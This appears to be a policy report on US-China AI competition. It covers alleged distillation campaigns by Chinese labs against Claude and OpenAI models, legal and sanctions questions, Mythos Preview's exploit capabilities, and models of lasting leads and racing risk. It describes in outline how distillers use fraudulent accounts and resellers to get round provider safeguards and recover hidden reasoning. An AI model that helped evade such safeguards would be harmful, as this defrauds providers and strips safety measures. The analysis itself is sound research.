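Convictions can also understate the theft of AI secrets. Ding copied files for about a year, and Google did not catch him until December 2023, some 19 months after he began. A more careful thief might have escaped notice, and prosecutors cannot easily try a suspect who has moved to China. A count of convictions also treats every case as equal, although the stolen weights of one frontier model could help China catch up more than all the self-driving files in the cases against Apple's former engineers.

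## How much do Chinese models owe to copying American ones?

Chinese developers have probably saved some months of work through distillation, which here means training their models on the answers of American ones, but nobody has published good evidence of how many. Anthropic says its lead of six to nine months would be about 18 months without distillation. If that is right, stopping distillation could add nine to twelve months to the lead, about as much as a year-long slowdown would take away. Sceptics think the effect is smaller and hard to express in months.

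### How distillation works

Developers build a language model in two main stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Post-training then turns it into something useful, such as an assistant that writes software. Distillation mostly happens during post-training.

In the simplest version, the developer sends a stronger model (the teacher) a large number of tasks and saves the replies. It throws away bad replies, such as programs that fail their tests, and trains its own model (the student) to predict the rest token by token. If x is the task and y₁ … yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's reply, training reduces

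loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss would be zero if the student gave every one of those tokens a probability of 1, and it would then write the same reply itself.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described a more powerful method in 2015, in which the student model learns the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Nathan Lambert points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that outsiders cannot do this with American models, because the companies do not reveal those probabilities. He prefers to call today's practice "training on synthetic data".

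The teacher's reasoning is often more useful than its final answer, because it shows the student how to work through similar problems. American companies therefore hide most of their models' reasoning or show only a summary, and distillers try to recover the full reasoning.

A developer can also use the stronger model (the teacher) to grade the weaker one (the student). In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Simple software can check a sum or run a program, but a person or a model has to judge a business plan or an essay. If the teacher scores these attempts against a list of criteria, the student learns from the teacher's judgement without training on its text.

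Distillation works best for skills that a written example can demonstrate, such as using software tools or planning a long programming job. It does not give the student model the teacher model's weights or provide the chips needed to train or run a model. "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen," said Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra in the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

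Chinese critics of the accusations point to the same limits. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that a developer cannot copy a model's internal design or efficiency from its answers. It cites DeepSeek, which developed and published its own methods for processing long texts with less computation.

Even copying the answers takes skill, and Lambert says researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher model's outputs. Reinforcement learning also requires the student's own attempts, and generating them uses most of the computing power, so a developer with few chips cannot avoid that computation by copying.

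Safeguards may not carry over either. A developer who wants to copy a model's programming skills has little reason to collect its refusals to write malware. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in the same interview that distillers often take a capability without its safety measures, and that some Chinese models readily do things that American companies work hard to prevent.

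Companies detect distillation mainly from the pattern of requests, because a single request usually looks innocent. Thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill, suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Account and network records may link the requests to a laboratory. This method can miss transcripts that a laboratory bought from a reseller, and no company can see what happens on a rival's platform. It can also wrongly attribute requests to a laboratory, because several laboratories and many ordinary customers may use the same reseller.

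### The allegations, from DeepSeek to seven laboratories

OpenAI's dispute with DeepSeek came first. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly tied to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and found ways around its restrictions. These claims don't establish how much of R1's ability came from the outputs of OpenAI's models.

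In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their replies) with its Claude models. It attributed 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said it had detected MiniMax's copying while it was still under way, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusation more credible, but the announcement does not include the records behind them, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

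In a White House memorandum of 23 April, NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios said the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, to copy American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he added that the resulting models appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy called the claim "pure slander". The State Department then told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

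In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic said Alibaba had run a bigger campaign, with 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

The most disputed allegation came in July, when Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, to build Kimi K3. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had enough time, since Anthropic had released Fable in June, little more than a month before K3 came out. That is too short to pre-train a model of K3's size, but Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last weeks of post-training. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to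 tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from his company's systems.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. In it they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies also said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

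The advisory is strong evidence that the campaigns took place, because three agencies with their own sources listed which American models each company had used. Its claim about their importance is harder to assess, because a list of the models that Moonshot queried does not show how much worse K3 would have been without them. A few months earlier, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, had conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

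The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than saying the government ordered them. They also said that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment. An embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

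Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, attributes campaigns to seven laboratories, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies had not named. StepFun is not among the seven.

| Laboratory | Exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
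| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

The numbers cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the laboratories by how much they rely on Claude. According to Anthropic, some of the exchanges also came from customers' requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded to Claude, passing off its replies as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. It saved at least some of the replies for training, but replies that it only passed on to customers did not improve Kimi.

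Anthropic's report gives little support to the claim about Fable and K3. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or a model of its class. In the attempt on Fable that it describes, Z.ai gave up because of the model's safeguards. But the American agencies may have seen requests that Anthropic did not, for example through other companies' cloud platforms.

### How much training data did they collect?

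Developers measure training data in tokens, so the number of exchanges means little without an estimate of their length. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for programming work in which the model reads long files. CyberScoop's summary of the advisory suggests a lower figure of very roughly 1,000, based on billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. Multiplying the number of exchanges by each estimate gives the following totals.

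| Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report (150,000) | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February report (16.4 million) | 16 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| Alibaba, September report (151 million) | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

Lambert compares these amounts with the data for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on. Its developers used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. He says a set ten times as large would be very reasonable, so Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected enough to improve their post-training noticeably. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model.

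Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's total is more than seven times the size of the Olmo 3 set. But the totals in the last two columns probably overstate the useful data, because each new request in a long conversation usually resends the earlier text. Distillers also discard many replies and use some requests to clean data they already have. Anthropic says most of Z.ai's exchanges over one ten-day period were for cleaning.

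A small amount of well-chosen data can still matter a lot. A pre-trained model has already learned a great deal about programming, for instance, but may not be able to break a large job into steps or recover from a mistake. A few thousand good examples of those skills can improve it more than millions of ordinary answers about code it can already handle. Lambert agrees that a laboratory without its own training process for some skill can get a massive boost by quickly distilling the model that is best at it. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected.

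A token count is even less informative when the stronger model grades the student's attempts. A score may be only one token long, but it shows which of those attempts the student should imitate. If Claude helps write the tasks or the grading criteria, the student can reuse them many times.

### Would the American lead be 18 months without distillation?

Chhabra gave the 18-month figure in the podcast with Baker in the summer of 2026. He put the current lead at six to nine months and said that without distillation it would "probably" be closer to 18. He did not say how Anthropic had calculated this. Anthropic also has an interest in a large estimate, because it wants the government to act against rivals who undercut its prices.

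Baker estimated OpenAI's lead at about six months. She agreed that distillation gives Chinese companies "a leg up", but said their researchers would have very capable models without it. She did not estimate what the lead would be without distillation.

Lambert is more sceptical. In February he wrote in Interconnects that distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' post-training, and especially not one that anyone could easily measure as a time gap. He wrote this before Anthropic reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, so he had much less copying in mind. But his argument about reinforcement learning does not depend on the amount, because a model trained on another model's outputs still has to learn from its own attempts.

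The history of the lag gives some reason to doubt the 18-month figure. The American agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. On Epoch AI's index, the longest Chinese lag since 2023 was 14 months, and it ended in May 2024. Chinese developers may have copied American models before the agencies noticed, but if systematic distillation began in late 2024, most of the fall from 14 months happened before it. American companies have sped up since, so the lag without distillation could be longer today than it was then.

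The shortage of chips makes Anthropic's figure look more plausible. The rough calculation from compute alone gave a lag of 10 to 18 months, but the measured lag is only three to eight months. Distillation could account for part of that difference, because it lets Chinese developers benefit from the teacher model's compute as well as their own. Claude's replies, for example, are generated on chips that Anthropic pays for. Lambert thinks getting access to an American model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. But more efficient methods and uncounted chips could also explain the difference, and the 18-month figure would be right only if distillation explained nearly all of it.

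Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test. According to EconoTimes, early results in October 2026 showed that they cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%. If other American companies' safeguards work as well, and distillation is worth nine months or more, the next few Chinese models should fall clearly further behind. A source quoted by The Business Times has already blamed better safeguards for part of a delay at Z.ai. But the November restrictions on rented chips should slow the same companies at the same time, which will make the effect of the safeguards harder to isolate.

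It is also uncertain whether a distilled model can surpass the model it learns from. Chhabra says distillation "keeps you behind" the frontier. Lambert replies that Anthropic's own Sonnet model was for a time better than the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. He thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese models will pass American ones this way. How copying affects the value of American speed is a separate question, since faster American progress also gives Chinese models better answers to learn from.

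### Is distillation theft?

No court has ruled that distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. Anthropic says the laboratories' methods of getting access included false identities, stolen account credentials and stolen payment cards. This is the clearest wrong in its account, because using a stolen card is a crime whether or not distillation is infringement.

Breach of contract is also fairly easy to argue. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms forbid the use it alleges. But a breach of contract is not theft, and Anthropic would have trouble enforcing an American judgment in China. Lambert adds that American academics and small developers worried for years about similar terms, but that nobody has taken action against them.

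Copyright is a weak basis for a claim against distillation. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so Anthropic probably has no copyright in text that Claude wrote on its own. A student model also mainly learns patterns from many replies rather than publishing copies of them.

A claim of trade-secret theft is stronger for a model's hidden reasoning than for its ordinary answers. A company can hardly call an answer secret when any paying customer can see it. But companies do take steps to hide their models' reasoning, and the law treats deception as an improper way to obtain a secret. The distillers could argue that studying a product's output is reverse engineering, which is legal if the product was obtained honestly. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether extracted outputs count as trade secrets, and suggests that charges of unauthorised computer access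 may fit the conduct better.

The White House considers small-scale or authorised distillation legitimate. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that officials describe only covert, industrial-scale copying as theft. This distinction is a matter of policy, not settled law. The training technique is the same in both cases, so whether distillation is called theft depends on fraud and scale.

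Many people found Anthropic's complaint hypocritical. Elon Musk responded to the February accusation by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". In September 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who sued it for downloading pirated books to train its models. The settlement came to around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

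Fudan University adds that Western researchers have distilled models too. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The university also complains that the American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not say so. The Cursor comparison is weaker, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, while Anthropic tries to keep Chinese companies from using its models.

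In response to the charge of hypocrisy, Just Security argues that authors can sue Anthropic in American courts, and have done so, while Anthropic has little hope of a remedy in China. It also argues that the US government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities away from the Chinese military, regardless of how American companies got their data.

Both answers have some merit, but neither shows that distillation violates intellectual property. In the authors' case, a California judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use and let the claims about pirated copies proceed. By the same reasoning, training on Claude's answers might be lawful even if the laboratories obtained them unlawfully. American developers who defend training on other people's writing would find it hard to argue that training on their own models' output is theft.

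### Sanctions and the bill in Congress

Export controls do not currently cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give the government a specific procedure for dealing with it. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 a week later. At that point it still had to pass both chambers.

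The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from American models, and the resellers who helped them. The government would publish their names. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The president could also freeze their assets.

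Despite its title, the bill does not define distillation as trade-secret theft. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that Congress add such a definition. The government could then more easily impose sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which covers significant theft of trade secrets.

The administration has done less about distillation than it has threatened to do. By June 2026 a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the White House held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation, but by mid-October the government had not listed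 any company for it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

A listing might not stop the copying. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, under its Chinese name Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic says that the company ran a large distillation campaign in the summer of 2026. The list restricts shipments of American technology, but a distiller needs only an account and an internet connection. Freezing assets would put more pressure on the laboratories and their resellers. It could also disrupt American businesses that use Chinese models, and China could retaliate by restricting its exports of critical minerals.

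Technical safeguards act faster than sanctions, but can affect innocent customers. Anthropic says its classifiers, the programs that look for distillation, may block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. The September advisory suggests going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. The Next Web objects that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out.

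## What would the United States lose if China took the lead?

A Chinese lead of a few months would probably do the most damage in cyber security, because attackers can use a new model within weeks, while armies and economies take longer to change. The gravest predictions concern a lasting Chinese advantage and depend on AI improving itself in a way the United States could not match. Premise 2 of the competition argument, that losing the lead would do grave harm, is therefore easier to defend for some kinds of lost lead than others.

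### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 scenario paper, Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened export controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. An American company releases a model that is as big an advance as Claude Mythos Preview was, and China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to secure their networks and set rules for AI. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and Washington has more leverage over Beijing in talks on AI and trade.

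In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster. Its military hackers get into more critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running cheaper and slightly weaker models.

China does not take the lead in the second scenario, although the paper's introduction warns that Chinese companies might overtake American ones. Much of the scenario's harm comes from China having powerful AI at all, or selling it cheaply, so an American lead would only delay that harm. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra made a similar point on the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast. He said Chinese models become a concern once they reach "certain thresholds of absolute capability", even if the gap with American models stays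 the same.

The military danger is that better software can improve weapons an army already has. Anthropic says a government could field new targeting or drone coordination abilities "in weeks, not years", and that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. AI could also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei compared the AI that companies are trying to build to a new country of 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in every field.

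The political danger is first to people inside China. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch, censor and arrest the rest, which limits how much they can repress. Anthropic fears that AI could do much of this work. In Xinjiang, security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and better models would make such systems cheaper and more thorough. But police can read people's messages with a year-old model, so an American lead gives Chinese citizens little protection.

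Anthropic adds that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is sceptical. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare this fear to the old American hope that the internet would spread democracy. They expect Chinese internet infrastructure to cause no extra repression under governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism. But governments that are already authoritarian could still use better tools to repress people more effectively.

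The leading country would influence world standards partly by being first, because other countries tend to adopt rules and technical choices that already exist. It would also gain influence through dependence, since a country that runs its hospitals and banks on Huawei data centres needs Huawei to maintain them. Ding replies that few AI systems are wholly American or wholly Chinese. The American company Perplexity, for example, has offered subscribers the Chinese models Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot, and earlier a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship. Buyers can change the values in an open-weight model more freely than those in a complete Chinese service.

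### What were six months with Mythos worth?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's selected partners could therefore repair their software first. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

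Mythos Preview's advantage was clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. These benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

Epoch AI had to rely on less direct evidence of how well Mythos Preview finds flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

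For about half a year, only American companies had models about as powerful as Mythos Preview. By mid-May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Around October, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was close to Mythos Preview in tests of exploiting flaws, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

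Some defenders used those months well. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Chinese state hackers with the same head start could presumably have worked as quickly, and the damage could have outlasted their lead. They would still have any data they stole, and if they had installed a hidden way into a network, they could return after its owner repaired the original flaw.

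Ding accepts part of this argument. He says Chinese regulations on software vulnerabilities might require a laboratory to tell the state what its model found, although he quotes a study that calls the rules ambiguous. But he is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and notes that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly well protected. Axios also found that people still had to direct these models and check their results.

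The episode gives reason to fear extensive espionage, and perhaps sabotage prepared in advance. It is much weaker evidence that half a year's exclusive access would let China defeat the United States. The American government would still have hackers, armed forces, and models only months behind China's.

### Could a small lead become permanent?

Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, thinks the United States could lose its lead in AI permanently. During the Cold War, the country could catch up with the Soviet Union by building more missiles. With AI, Brose says, there is "such a thing as losing a lead that is never recoverable", because the leader's AI keeps building better AI. Thiessen (2026) quotes him in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column against slowing AI development.

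In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the country leading in AI would gain hacking abilities that could cripple much of an enemy's military. He also thought its economy could grow by tens of percent a year, enough to dwarf other economies within a decade.

Whether a lead grows or fades can be put as a simple equation. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, models a leading economy and a following one. Let G be the gap in the quality of their AI, measured as the logarithm of the leader's quality divided by the follower's. If nothing else affects the gap, it changes at the rate

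dG/dt = λG.

If λ is negative, the gap, G, shrinks and the follower catches up. At −0.15, a central estimate based on how fast the value of past research fades, G halves in about 4.6 years. If λ is positive, the gap widens faster as it grows. At 0.5, the highest value Sytsma considers, G doubles every 1.4 years.

The figure of 0.5 comes from a rough calculation of what automated AI research could do for the leader:

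λ ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4.

Here 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of AI software progress on a logarithmic scale, and m is how many times faster that progress becomes once AI does the research. s is the share of software progress that matters for overall quality, and θ is the share of the extra speed that the leader keeps after rivals have learned or copied the rest. Sytsma sets m at 4, s at one half and θ at one quarter, which gives about 0.5. If rivals learned or copied all of the extra speed, θ would be zero and self-improvement would add nothing to the gap.

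The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. Suppose instead that a follower six months behind automates its research six months after the leader does, and that research becomes four times as fast in each country. In those six months the leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The difference in ability grows fourfold, but the follower still reaches each new level only six months after the leader.

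A lead therefore becomes permanent only if something stops the follower from taking the same path. The leader might use its temporary advantage to sabotage the follower's data centres or force it to stop. Or the follower might lack the chips to speed up as much. Anthropic relies on the second possibility when it says that more compute leads to better algorithms, and from there to "a durable lead in AI itself". By this reasoning, the United States is better placed to keep a lead, because it has several times as much compute as China. If China took the lead through a discovery, its shortage of chips would make that lead hard to keep.

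Sytsma finds a second route to lasting dominance that needs no self-improving AI. Companies learn from using AI, which makes it better, so more companies use it. Let β be how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ how strongly better technology widens its use. If hardware is plentiful and both gaps would fade on their own, they grow anyway when

βρ > λₓλ_z,

where λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the gaps in technology and in use would otherwise fade. If both rates are −0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. A lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, but grows if they are both 0.9.

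Nobody has measured β or ρ for AI this advanced, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of values, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. In some, the follower caught up, while in others even a modest head start grew into extreme dominance. The results show that a lasting advantage is possible under the study's assumptions, but not how likely it is. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that the leader keeps control of its AI.

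### Inventing AI first or using it most

Ding thinks this view of the competition puts too much weight on who invents something first. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that change work in most of the economy. They took decades to change the balance of power, mainly because companies and armies had to reorganise to use them. Electricity changed armies gradually, and more through communications, transport and logistics than through spectacular new weapons.

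On this view, a country gains power by spreading a technology widely, and Ding thinks China is bad at that. Its companies adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong suppliers such as Alibaba. He also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military, although Amodei and others often assume the opposite. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a few months' lead in models matters little, and export controls that push China to build its own chip industry look less attractive.

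One objection is that AI, unlike electricity, already helps to build its own successors. Ding considers this briefly and answers with an experiment in which OpenAI had AI write an entire software product. The team, which began with three engineers, had to reorganise its work around the AI, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up bad code. Ding expects a whole economy or army to take far longer to reorganise.

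That is good evidence that organisations adapt slowly to today's AI, but weaker evidence about later systems that might fix the problems they create. The history of electricity also fits some uses of AI better than others. Firefox's developers could use Mythos Preview to find bugs without first building factories or retraining an army. Changes made entirely in software can be very fast, while those that need machines, buildings or new habits will probably stay slow for longer.

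Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, agree with Ding that use matters more than invention, but they think China is ahead in use, perhaps by years. They point to its industrial robots, automated ports and hospitals. The two views rest partly on different measures, since Ding's include cloud computing, which is mostly office technology, and theirs include factory robots. If Klaassen and McDonald are right, China could gain an economic advantage without ever having the best model, and developing AI at full speed in American laboratories would do little to prevent that.

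The same gap between having AI and using it weakens the claim that the leader would dominate militarily. Bauschard points out that a country needs minerals, factories, engineers, supply chains and trained units before a better model gives it better drones. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Anthropic claims they need only weeks, citing the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. But Ding says a lot of evidence shows that people have overhyped AI in drones, and an army at war adapts faster than one at peace.

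Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University studied dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and told Lawfare that Chinese military experts worry that the gap with the United States may be widening. They also doubt that China can develop all the parts of an AI-enabled weapons system. Over the medium to long term, however, they hope to use AI to leapfrog the American military.

### Level, months ahead or ahead for good

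"Losing the lead" could mean that China catches up, leads by some months, or gains an advantage the United States cannot reverse. People often speak of these as one event.

If China caught up, the United States would lose the time it now has to prepare for each new Chinese ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that while the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, defenders can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model of equal skill. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, matched June's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

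Chinese models have already come within two or three months of American ones without any visible change in the balance of power. This is mildly reassuring, though a successful spying campaign would not be visible, and future models will be able to do more harm.

If China led by months, it would have the exclusive access that American companies had with Mythos Preview. The harm would depend partly on what the developer did with the model. If it published the weights at once, as Chinese developers often have, American defenders could use the model on the same day as Chinese hackers. If it shared the model only with the Chinese state, those hackers would get a head start. American companies could also help keep the lead short by studying and copying the Chinese model, as Chinese companies now do with American models.

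The evidence for a lasting Chinese advantage is the weakest, because it comes from economic models and arguments about machines that do not exist yet. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* argues that AI has no single threshold beyond which a country gains a decisive advantage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that even if one of the two countries built AGI, that country would have to turn it into wealth and military power at a cost that made it worth using, and might sometimes fail.

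The country that feared falling behind might also try to stop the other. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI. The United States might be just as tempted to act against a Chinese project. Such a conflict would be a grave harm in itself, and fear of a permanent lead could cause it even if no such lead was possible.

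An unlikely outcome can still dominate the comparison in premise 6 if it is bad enough. If permanent Chinese dominance were a thousand times as harmful as a few months of Chinese leadership, a 1% chance of it would count ten times as much as the certainty of a short lead. But if the chance of permanent dominance were 1% without a safety rule and 1.1% with it, opponents could blame the rule for only the additional tenth of a percentage point.

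## Does a close race make AI more dangerous?

A close race probably makes AI more dangerous, because a careful developer can lose to a careless one. Theory supports this better than experiments do. China may not be the most important rival, since the closest competitors of American laboratories are usually other American laboratories.

Premise 6 of the competition argument is a comparison between the harm of losing the lead and the harm that a safety measure would prevent. If racing itself makes a disaster more likely, moving faster is a risk even for the country that wins.

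### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

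A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose e is 1 and two teams know each other's capability, which is 0.8 for Team A and 0.6 for Team B, so A leads by 0.2. If both teams are completely safe, A wins. B gains nothing from A's success, so it has reason to overtake A by lowering its safety to just under 0.8. A then takes slightly fewer precautions to regain the lead, B responds by taking fewer still, and this continues until B takes none. A still wins, but its safety level has fallen to 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

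If e is only 0.5, the teams stop sooner, when A's safety level is 0.4. To win from there, B would have to go down to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1. If it lets A win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2 to B, so it has no reason to cut further. In general, the leader's safety level is

s = Δ / e,

where Δ is its lead in capability, and s cannot go above 1. A bigger lead makes the winner safer, and so does less hostility.

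Armstrong and his co-authors also work out what happens when teams know less. Here n is the number of teams, and µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. The model picks each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. When nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, every team chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

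| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 5 | Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1.3% |
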